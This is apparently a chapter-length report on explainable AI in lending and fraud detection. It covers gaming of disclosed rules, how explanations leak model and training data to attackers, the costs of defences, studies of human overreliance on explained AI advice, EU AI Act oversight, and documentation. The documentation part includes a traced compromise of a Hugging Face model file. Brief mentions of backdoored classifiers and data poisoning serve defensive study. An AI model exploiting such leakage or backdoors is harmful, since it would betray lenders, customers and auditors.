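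Simplicity limits some of this. With the penalty of 0.01 from the CORELS example, each rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point, so it must cover at least 1% of the training cases. In a dataset of 10,000 loans, each rule would cover at least 100. This makes it harder to single out one borrower, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

The lender can also keep its points score private. Its engineers can still read it, so most of the security benefits of inspection don't depend on publication.

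### When people change their behaviour

Copying a model takes some skill, but anyone can act on a rule they know. A loan applicant who learns that missed payments count against them may start paying on time. This makes them a safer borrower, so the lender benefits from disclosing the rule.

Another applicant, whose debt is 41% of their income, might ask a relative to take over a small loan until the lender has decided. Their recorded debt drops to 39%, and the formula's estimate of their odds of default falls by a factor of about 4.5. But they are about as likely to default as before, so the formula will now underestimate their risk.

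An honest change can have the same effect. If people who stay in one job for many years repay more often because they are cautious, someone who stays in a job to satisfy the formula won't become more cautious by doing so.

The lender's design of a rule affects how much applicants try to game it. The step at 40% gives the full reward for a change of two percentage points, whereas a gradual curve would give only a small reward for the same change. Who records the input also matters. An applicant can easily exaggerate their years in a job on a form, but has much less control over a payment history that other banks report.

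A lender could test whether its explanations help applicants become more creditworthy or mainly help them raise their scores. It would give detailed reasons to a random half of applicants and track who repays. If applicants who later qualify with the help of detailed reasons default more often than others with the same score, they have probably improved their scores more than their creditworthiness.

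Fraud detection has no such benefit to offset the harm, because the bank doesn't want fraudsters to make better payments. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) warns that counterfactuals in particular can show adversaries which input changes would alter the output. Milli and colleagues list gaming among the valid reasons for keeping a model secret. Neither paper measures how much disclosure increases gaming.

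### Whether to keep the rule secret

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Supporters of open models apply this to AI. They argue that a detector that depends on secrecy will fail as soon as somebody understands it, and the extraction experiments show that outsiders can learn a lot from a model's answers.

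Defenders of secrecy argue that a fraud rule loses value once fraudsters know it. A good cipher still protects a message when the attacker has read the algorithm, because the attacker lacks the key. A fraud score has no separate key, so anyone who knows its design, meaning its weights and threshold, can plan a payment that avoids being flagged.

In Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters, secrecy made the attack harder but didn't stop it, because spammers who got no feedback from the filter could still get through by adding more innocent words. A bank therefore has reason to keep its exact thresholds confidential, but should assume that fraudsters will eventually learn them.

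Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful here because owners can replace their keys. A bank could disclose what kinds of information its detector uses, how well it performs and who is responsible for it, while keeping the thresholds secret, like a key, and changing them when fraudsters seem to have adapted. This works less well for lending. Applicants have a stronger claim to know why the lender refused them, and inputs such as payment history are hard to fake, so the lender gains less from secrecy.

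OWASP's catalogue recommends both explainability and hiding confidence scores, but these controls work against each other when they apply to the same audience. Anyone who receives all the contributions in our lender's formula already has three of its four numbers, whether or not the lender hides the score. Oksuz and colleagues report a similar result for MemGuard, a defence that distorts confidence scores to prevent membership inference. Attacks that also used explanations still ranked a training record above a non-training record about 87% to 89% of the time. The two controls fit together better if the organisation explains decisions to its own reviewers and hides scores from strangers.

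### What the defences cost

Tiered access applies this idea more widely. The lender could send applicants their recorded data and the main reasons in words, show reviewers the contributions in each case they handle, and give auditors the whole model. Showing applicants data they already know reveals little about the formula and lets them spot errors, but it makes a stolen letter more harmful. Applicants can't check the lender's calculation themselves, so they depend on the auditor. Reviewers and auditors become more attractive targets, because an attacker who gets into their accounts gets the detailed explanations. Oksuz and colleagues classify access control as a proposal that researchers have not yet tested against these attacks.

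Coarser reasons give less protection than they seem to. If the lender rounds every contribution to the nearest half, our applicant sees 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Dividing as before gives weights of 0.75, 1.5 and −0.17, which are close for the two inputs that matter most, and comparing letters would narrow down the rest. Luo and colleagues limited each Shapley value to 5, 10 or 20 levels. This hindered an attacker without data on similar people but barely affected one who had it. It also made the explanations less useful, because different people could get identical ones.

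Releasing fewer Shapley values limits how many features an attacker can recover, but the features whose values are released stay just as exposed. When Luo and colleagues released only the most important 20% of Shapley values on the census data, the attack's average error on the matching features was 8%, compared with 9% when they released all the values. A letter that names one or two reasons therefore protects the inputs it leaves out, but explains the decision less completely.

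Distorting explanations can work well against a particular attack. In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues report that clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations cut leakage from membership inference by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. They did not test these defenses against copying a model or reconstructing inputs. In a study by Yan and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than 0.7 percentage points.

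Query limits slow down anyone who needs thousands of answers, but some attacks need very few. An attacker using the method of Hamdache and colleagues needs one query per target, after practising on about 30 records whose membership in the training data they already know. Attackers can also get around limits by spreading queries over several accounts, and refused applicants can compare letters. Strict limits also interfere with legitimate tests. Auditors can need thousands of queries, so the lender would have to give them a much higher limit than it gives customers.

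Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee for people in the training data. During training, the developer limits each record's influence and adds random noise, so that for any possible result:

probability with a person's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Apart from that allowance, including someone's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is very weak.

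The noise makes models less accurate. In the experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues, the brain-wave model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% with ε at 10 and to 82% with ε at 1. The accuracy of a second model, which located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, fell from 100% to 86% and 40% at the same settings. Counterfactuals also undermined the protection. With ε at 3, the attack on the brain-wave model was right for 79% of records, slightly more than for the unprotected model. With ε at 1 it was right for 43%, but that figure is hard to interpret because an attacker can always reach at least 50% by giving the more common answer every time.

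The way Ezzeddine and colleagues built their explanations may account for much of this. They built the counterfactual program from the original training data, so the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model can't weaken the model's guarantee. Other researchers have trained explainable boosting machines with differential privacy, with what Ezzeddine and colleagues call promising accuracy. An organisation that wants to publish a readable model could use this method to protect the people in its training data.

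Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it doesn't protect the applicant to whom a lender is explaining its decision. Luo and colleagues argue that it can't sensibly protect that applicant, because it would require any two applicants to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations. For example, an applicant with two missed payments and one with none would get nearly the same explanation.

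## Whether explanations help human reviewers catch errors

An organisation can keep detailed explanations from attackers by showing them only to its own reviewers, but this is worthwhile only if the explanations help reviewers make better decisions. A reviewer has to accept the model's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong output "overreliance".

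An explanation can make reviewers accept more outputs without making them any better at telling right from wrong. Suppose a bank's fraud detector judges 100 payments and gets 70 of them right. These invented figures show how an analyst might do with different kinds of help:

| | Output only | With a convincing explanation | With a useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 70) | 56 | 62 | 62 |
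| Wrong outputs overridden (of 30) | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 74 | 80 |

The convincing explanation makes the analyst accept 12 more outputs, but only six of them are correct and the other six are wrong, so accuracy stays the same. A bank that tracked only how often its analysts agreed with the detector would prefer the convincing explanation to the useful one.

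### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Some people could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

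The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model was better than they were.

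The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced the first, an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The second was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The two groups followed the model about equally closely, but a later analysis found that those who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price. People without any model did best on this apartment.

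The second experiment repeated the test with 750 new people and with prices cut to a tenth, which brought them closer to the US median. The results were much the same.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

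Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight people gave the predictions did not differ significantly between the two-input model, whose internal weights were visible, and the eight-input model, whose internal weights were hidden. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

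The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people correct the model less. The warning made people correct the model more, and among those who received it, there was no significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't.

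Readable models can still help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights, noticed how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and used this to design apartments that the model would misprice. They had time to study the whole model, whereas their participants had to judge one apartment after another. This supports reading a model before release, as the doctors and engineers in earlier sections did, but it is a reason not to show reviewers the weights for every case.

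### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many early studies found that people made better decisions with explained AI advice than alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in almost all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have helped. In one such study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained advice, while the AI alone did so 87% of the time.

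Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument.

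On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. With LIME's highlights added, they scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. They often helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less. Highlights chosen by a person did not lead to significantly better decisions than LIME's, so the poor quality of LIME's highlights does not explain the lack of improvement.

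*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine papers and measured effects in standard deviations of people's accuracy. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of five points.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
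|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained AI advice against the AI's prediction alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

On that scale, people given AI advice with explanations scored about six points higher than people with no help, but less than one point higher than people given the prediction alone, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The second comparison rests on 11 experimental groups, and Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so it does not isolate the effect of other kinds of explanation. They estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and real benefit.

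A larger update, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 27 papers. Its comparison of advice with and without explanations includes 7,706 participants, and the added gain from explanations is again small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

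### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models can argue for an answer in fluent prose, which might help reviewers more than a list of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, depending on their group.

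Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy between participants, after allowing for the difference between the two tasks. It did affect how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3% of the variation. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, but extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

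Another possibility is to show reviewers the separate judgments behind an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each listing, and some participants also saw its verdicts based on the photos alone and on the specifications alone. Half of the participants also got written explanations. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI would be right on 75% of them.

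| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 54.1 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 58.0 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

The figures are per 100 decisions, so the maximum is 75 in the first column and 25 in the second. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, or about three percentage points. This increase was significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had preregistered, but the 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to a 33% increase in the odds. With explanations, people accepted 75% of the right advice instead of 70%, and overrode 38% of the wrong advice instead of 40%, though the second difference could easily be chance. The study found no sign that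 explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Accuracy rose because people accepted more advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups did. About two-thirds of overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Seeing the separate verdicts changed people's behaviour when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, people accepted more of the correct advice (80% instead of 71%) but caught fewer mistakes (25% instead of 38%). The researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed.

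One clear result goes in the other direction. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, choosing questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written reasoning scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The people who saw the reasoning accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% instead of 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% instead of 28%). The last column of the invented table shows this pattern.

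Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one may be a copying error. Even so, the effect is large. It did not appear with visual puzzles, where people who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16% of its mistakes. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. It barely changed after they read the explanation, at 49%, but they became more confident.

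### Why the reasons don't expose the error

In the apartment experiments, the weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself. The model with eight visible weights gave people the most to read and led to the worst results on ordinary apartments. Reviewers with a long queue of cases probably have even less attention to give each one.

People may also assume that a system is competent simply because it gives explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. Their own participants may have treated matching photo and specification verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its errors.

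An explanation of how the AI reached its answer may also contain no new evidence about the case. If a language model says that a car's price is reasonable because of its low mileage, a buyer who doesn't know what such cars usually cost is no better able to judge the claim. An LSAT question, however, contains everything needed to check the argument, which could explain why written reasoning helped there. If an explanation is also unfaithful, the reviewer may spend time checking reasons that had nothing to do with the output.

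*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that tasks and explanations both vary in how much effort they take to work through, and presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to engage with them. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a wrong fraud decision creates 30 minutes of extra work for an analyst later, and the detector is wrong in one case out of 20. Even a perfect check then saves the analyst an average of only 30 / 20 = 1.5 minutes per case. A five-minute check isn't worth doing, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to one minute. If the detector improves to one error in 100 cases, the check saves an average of just 18 seconds. The analyst may then reasonably stop checking, even though each remaining mistake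 is just as harmful to customers.

### What could help

In the apartment experiments, the harm from visible weights disappeared when people made their own estimates first. This step is easy to arrange, but the reviewer must do the whole task unaided, so much of the time the AI was supposed to save is lost. Estimating first also doesn't prevent overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked medical doctors to diagnose each case before they saw the AI's suggestion. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

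Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust in the AI after every case, and used the ratings to decide what the AI showed them next. When someone's trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and made final decisions more accurate for both doctors and laypeople. Giving such reasons every time helped less. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance, though the researchers tested it only with laypeople. An employer would find the method hard to copy, because participants learned the correct answer after each case and reported their trust honestly. The researchers also tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

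Confidence scores are easier to produce than explanations, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues they helped as much. But the scores have to match how often the AI is right, and the researchers first had to correct them for the review tasks. Results elsewhere are mixed. In the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 38% of its mistakes, the highest rate of any group, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, probabilities didn't improve accuracy. Confidence scores are also a weak defence against an attacker who changes an input until the model misjudges it with high confidence.

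The organisation could also send reviewers fewer cases. Cohen and colleagues used their puzzle data to calculate the effect of accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and leaving only the rest to people. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided every case. But this result is calculated from existing answers, and the policy would remove human review from cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

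For security, warnings about unusual cases seem more promising. They worked in the apartment experiment because they directed people to the relevant feature, but the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A bank would need a separate program to find unusual payments, and if most of its warnings were false, analysts would probably learn to ignore them.

### From crowd workers to professionals

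Most of these participants were crowd workers who earned a few dollars for less than half an hour's work. Professionals know more about their field and can have information the model lacks, which should help them notice mistakes. In the used-car study, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often.

Other differences probably make professional review harder. In the experiments, the AI was wrong in roughly 15% to 40% of cases, and participants in several of them were told the right answer each time. A bank's reviewers may see one mistake in hundreds of cases and never learn about the ones they missed. They may also have a manager who wants the queue cleared, or who will blame them for an override that turns out badly.

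Srinivasan and Thomason's study of doctors is the closest evidence here on professionals. Doctors who were always shown an explanation supporting the AI's diagnosis made less accurate decisions than those shown only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence. This suggests that medical training doesn't remove the problem. But each group had only 20 doctors, recruited online, who diagnosed synthetic patients from multiple-choice options with a simulated AI. There is even less evidence on security analysts, and researchers have mostly tested explanations meant for them without involving analysts.

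### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly (for example, with the help of interpretation tools), override the output and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

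These rules address some obstacles, such as reviewers lacking the authority to override an output, which would prevent them from correcting it however good the explanation. But a provider could supply an explanation, a training course and an override button, and its reviewers might still miss most errors. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which they must catch them. The experiments also give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough to prevent it.

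For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps most if they make different mistakes. If each misses 60% of wrong outputs, as people did in the used-car study, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 36% of them. If the same persuasive outputs mislead both people, the figure could stay close to 60%.

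*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it anyway can make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithm to the employee who approved its output. That would make accountability worse, even if the records correctly showed who had approved what.

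The experiments support much of Green's objection, especially where a policy relies on explanations to make reviewers effective. But on beer reviews, people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone, so human review doesn't always fail. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, testing and risk management, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Green's proposed remedy allows for differences in how well oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

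A bank could gather such evidence by mixing past cases with known answers into its analysts' normal queue. Some analysts would see only the detector's output, and others would also see the explanation. The bank would report how many correct outputs the analysts in each group accepted and how many wrong ones they overrode. It would need a lot of cases. If one output in 100 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten errors. Adding errors would make the result more precise, but analysts who noticed that mistakes were more common than in real work would probably check more carefully than usual.

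## Documenting the model and the system around it

An analyst reviewing a flagged business payment can't tell from the detector's explanation that the bank never tested the detector on business accounts. The analyst will know this only if the testers wrote it down and the bank passed it on.

### What each document lets a reader do

In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and which uses they recommend. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) compares a biased dataset to a faulty resistor, because the effects of both spread through the whole system and are hard to trace to their source. A lender that wants to train a model on another bank's loans could learn from the datasheet that the data leave out every applicant the bank refused.

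A model card describes one trained model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces the original headings, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed. They include intended use, training data, test results for different groups, and caveats. A short card for the lender's formula might look like this, with invented figures:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Loan score, version 1.4: a formula with three inputs (missed payments, debt above 40% of income, years in job) |
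| Intended use | Deciding on personal loans of up to €15,000, with refusal above a 50% risk of default |
| Excluded uses | Business loans, mortgages, setting interest rates, detecting fraud |
| Training data | 20,000 personal loans from 2019 to 2023, with no data on people the lender refused |
| Test results | Would have refused 8% of 3,600 later borrowers who repaid: 12% of those under 30, 7% of those aged 30 to 59, and 3% of those aged 60 or over |
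| Known limits | Gives too much credit for very long employment |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier if defaults rise by two percentage points |

The breakdown by age may be the most useful entry. The overall figure of 8% doesn't show that the score wrongly refuses reliable borrowers under 30 four times as often as those over 60, probably because young people haven't had time to spend many years in a job. A branch manager can see from the excluded uses that the score shouldn't be used for a mortgage, and an auditor can check the owner and review date.

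A system card covers the whole product, including the model, the data it receives, the filters around it and the people who oversee it. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The lender's system card would record where the figures on missed payments come from and whether staff can override the score. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, and Meta has published 22 for systems such as those ranking posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Blueprints of Trust* also proposes that system cards list safety flaws and their fixes under permanent identifiers, as security teams already do for software vulnerabilities. A deployer could then check whether its version still has a particular flaw.

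The EU AI Act requires providers to document high-risk systems, which include most AI credit scoring. Under Article 11, the provider must write a technical file before putting the system on the market and keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, test reports, cybersecurity measures and later changes. Regulators and assessors use the file to check whether the system complies with the Act. Article 13 requires separate instructions for use for deployers, covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to oversee it.

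A software bill of materials lists a program's components, where each came from and what it depends on, and it can link components to public records of known vulnerabilities, according to *TAIBOM* (2025). An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training settings. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* that a model card mainly describes how a model behaves and what it is for, whereas an AI bill of materials puts supply-chain information into a format that software can read. A program can therefore search thousands of these bills in seconds.

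### Tracing a compromised component

Suppose the bank's fraud detector uses a language model to read the messages attached to payments. The bank downloaded version 2.1 of this model from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. The publisher then announces that, for three days in March, an attacker had replaced the model file with one that runs malicious code when someone loads it.

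The bank first searches its inventory for the language model. It finds the model in the fraud detector and in a customer chatbot, but not in the loan score, so it can leave the loan score running. Without an inventory, the bank would have to ask every team and supplier whether they use the model.

Both entries give the version as 2.1, but the attacker kept the version number, so it can't show which file a system is running. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends relying on cryptographic hashes instead of version names, so that a check identifies the file itself. The bank therefore computes the hash of the file each system is running. It compares this with the hash it recorded when it approved the model and with the hashes the publisher has released for the genuine and malicious files.

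| Hash of the running file | What it means | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the approved file, which is genuine | The attack missed this system | Keeps it running |
| Matches the approved file, which is malicious | The bank approved the attacker's file | Removes it and reviews how it approves models |
| Doesn't match the approved file | Someone changed the file after approval, perhaps in an unrecorded update | Takes the system offline and investigates |

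If a system ran the malicious file, the bank restores a version it trusts and checks its logs to see what the system did in the meantime.

This only works if the inventory is complete. A program that compiles the list by scanning code can miss components that the system loads only while it runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials* suggests comparing the list with what actually runs, and including the container image, which packages an application with the software it needs. A supplier's product may also contain the language model without the bank knowing. If a team has trained the model further, the new file has a different hash, so the bank can trace it only if the inventory names the original model.

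Security teams already use bills of materials this way for ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study in which researchers scanned the components listed in such bills and found that popular components with severe vulnerabilities were widely used. The lists made these components easy to find, but someone still had to replace them.

### What a signature proves

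An attacker who can replace a model file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature protects against this, as long as the attacker doesn't have the publisher's private key. If the signature is valid, someone with that key signed the file and nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest, that the model is safe or that its model card is accurate. The dishonest supplier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could validly sign its backdoored loan classifier. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that hashes and signatures along the data supply chain ensure that nobody has tampered with the data, but a signature can't reveal tampering from before the signing.

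Developers can also sign evidence about how they trained a model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed bill of materials during training, and AICert, which uses secure hardware to link a model to its training settings and the hashes of its datasets. With such evidence, the bank could check that its supplier trained on the agreed data. But if an attacker had poisoned the data before training, the hashes would still match.

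### How complete real documentation is

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But the 32,111 cards often left out what a cautious user would most want to know. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3% of them, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. The 100 most downloaded models did better, with limitations in 39% of their cards and evaluation in 47%. Cards that gave test results usually reported only overall figures, which would hide the age gap in the lender's card.

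Erfan and colleagues generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and published their results in July 2026. Their tool found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, close to Liang and colleagues' 17.4% from 2022. Liang and colleagues counted only models with cards, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little evidence of progress. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, training data for 39% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. It found no statement of intended use for any model, probably more because of flaws in the tool than omissions by developers.

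*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a smaller review of 100 Hugging Face cards, found better coverage, but it counted even superficial mentions, and many cards contained little more than that. More than 90% of the cards covered evaluation metrics, and about 65% covered safety evaluation. Over 80% omitted interpretability, so most cards gave users no information about whether they could understand how the model works. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard for software to compare models.

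Model cards often omit security too. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. Five were for models whose documentation earlier studies had praised. All ten covered the quality of data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protected the model against outside attackers, although the guidelines often ask for this.

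The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models and business practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

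Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators, made others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. These four scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the rest, but transparency also declined. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

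There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. On 13 October 2026, the Brazilian business magazine Exame still reported the 2025 results as the latest, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

Scores like these depend heavily on the questions asked. xAI came joint last in the Index, but Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%, one of their highest company scores. They give 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, whereas the Index also covers training data, computing power and what happens after release in detail. The two teams may also have assessed different xAI models, since Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025. A buyer should therefore check the answers to the questions that matter for its own use rather than rely on the total.

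### Whether documentation changes what people do

Boyd (2020) wrote in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* that "we don't yet know how these interventions will be adopted and used". There is still little evidence, and most of it is about what people download or disclose, not whether they use AI more safely.

Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They published the cards in two batches and compared the change in downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with that of 92 similar models. Downloads in one batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%). The other batch showed no clear effect, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The increase shows only that documentation attracted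 users. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone read the limitations or decided against a model because of them.

The Index provides some evidence that outside pressure changes what companies disclose. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports, and those that did revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the effect depended on companies' cooperation, and the share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

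Outsiders can also hold a company to a public promise to publish documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Holding a company accountable for publishing documents is easier than holding it accountable for what its model does.

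A better test would be to give some teams a model with a full card and others the same model without one, then count how many in each group use it for something the card excludes. Strong evidence would also come from cases where a regulator found a false or missing document and then made the provider fix or withdraw the system.

### Common failures and how to reduce them

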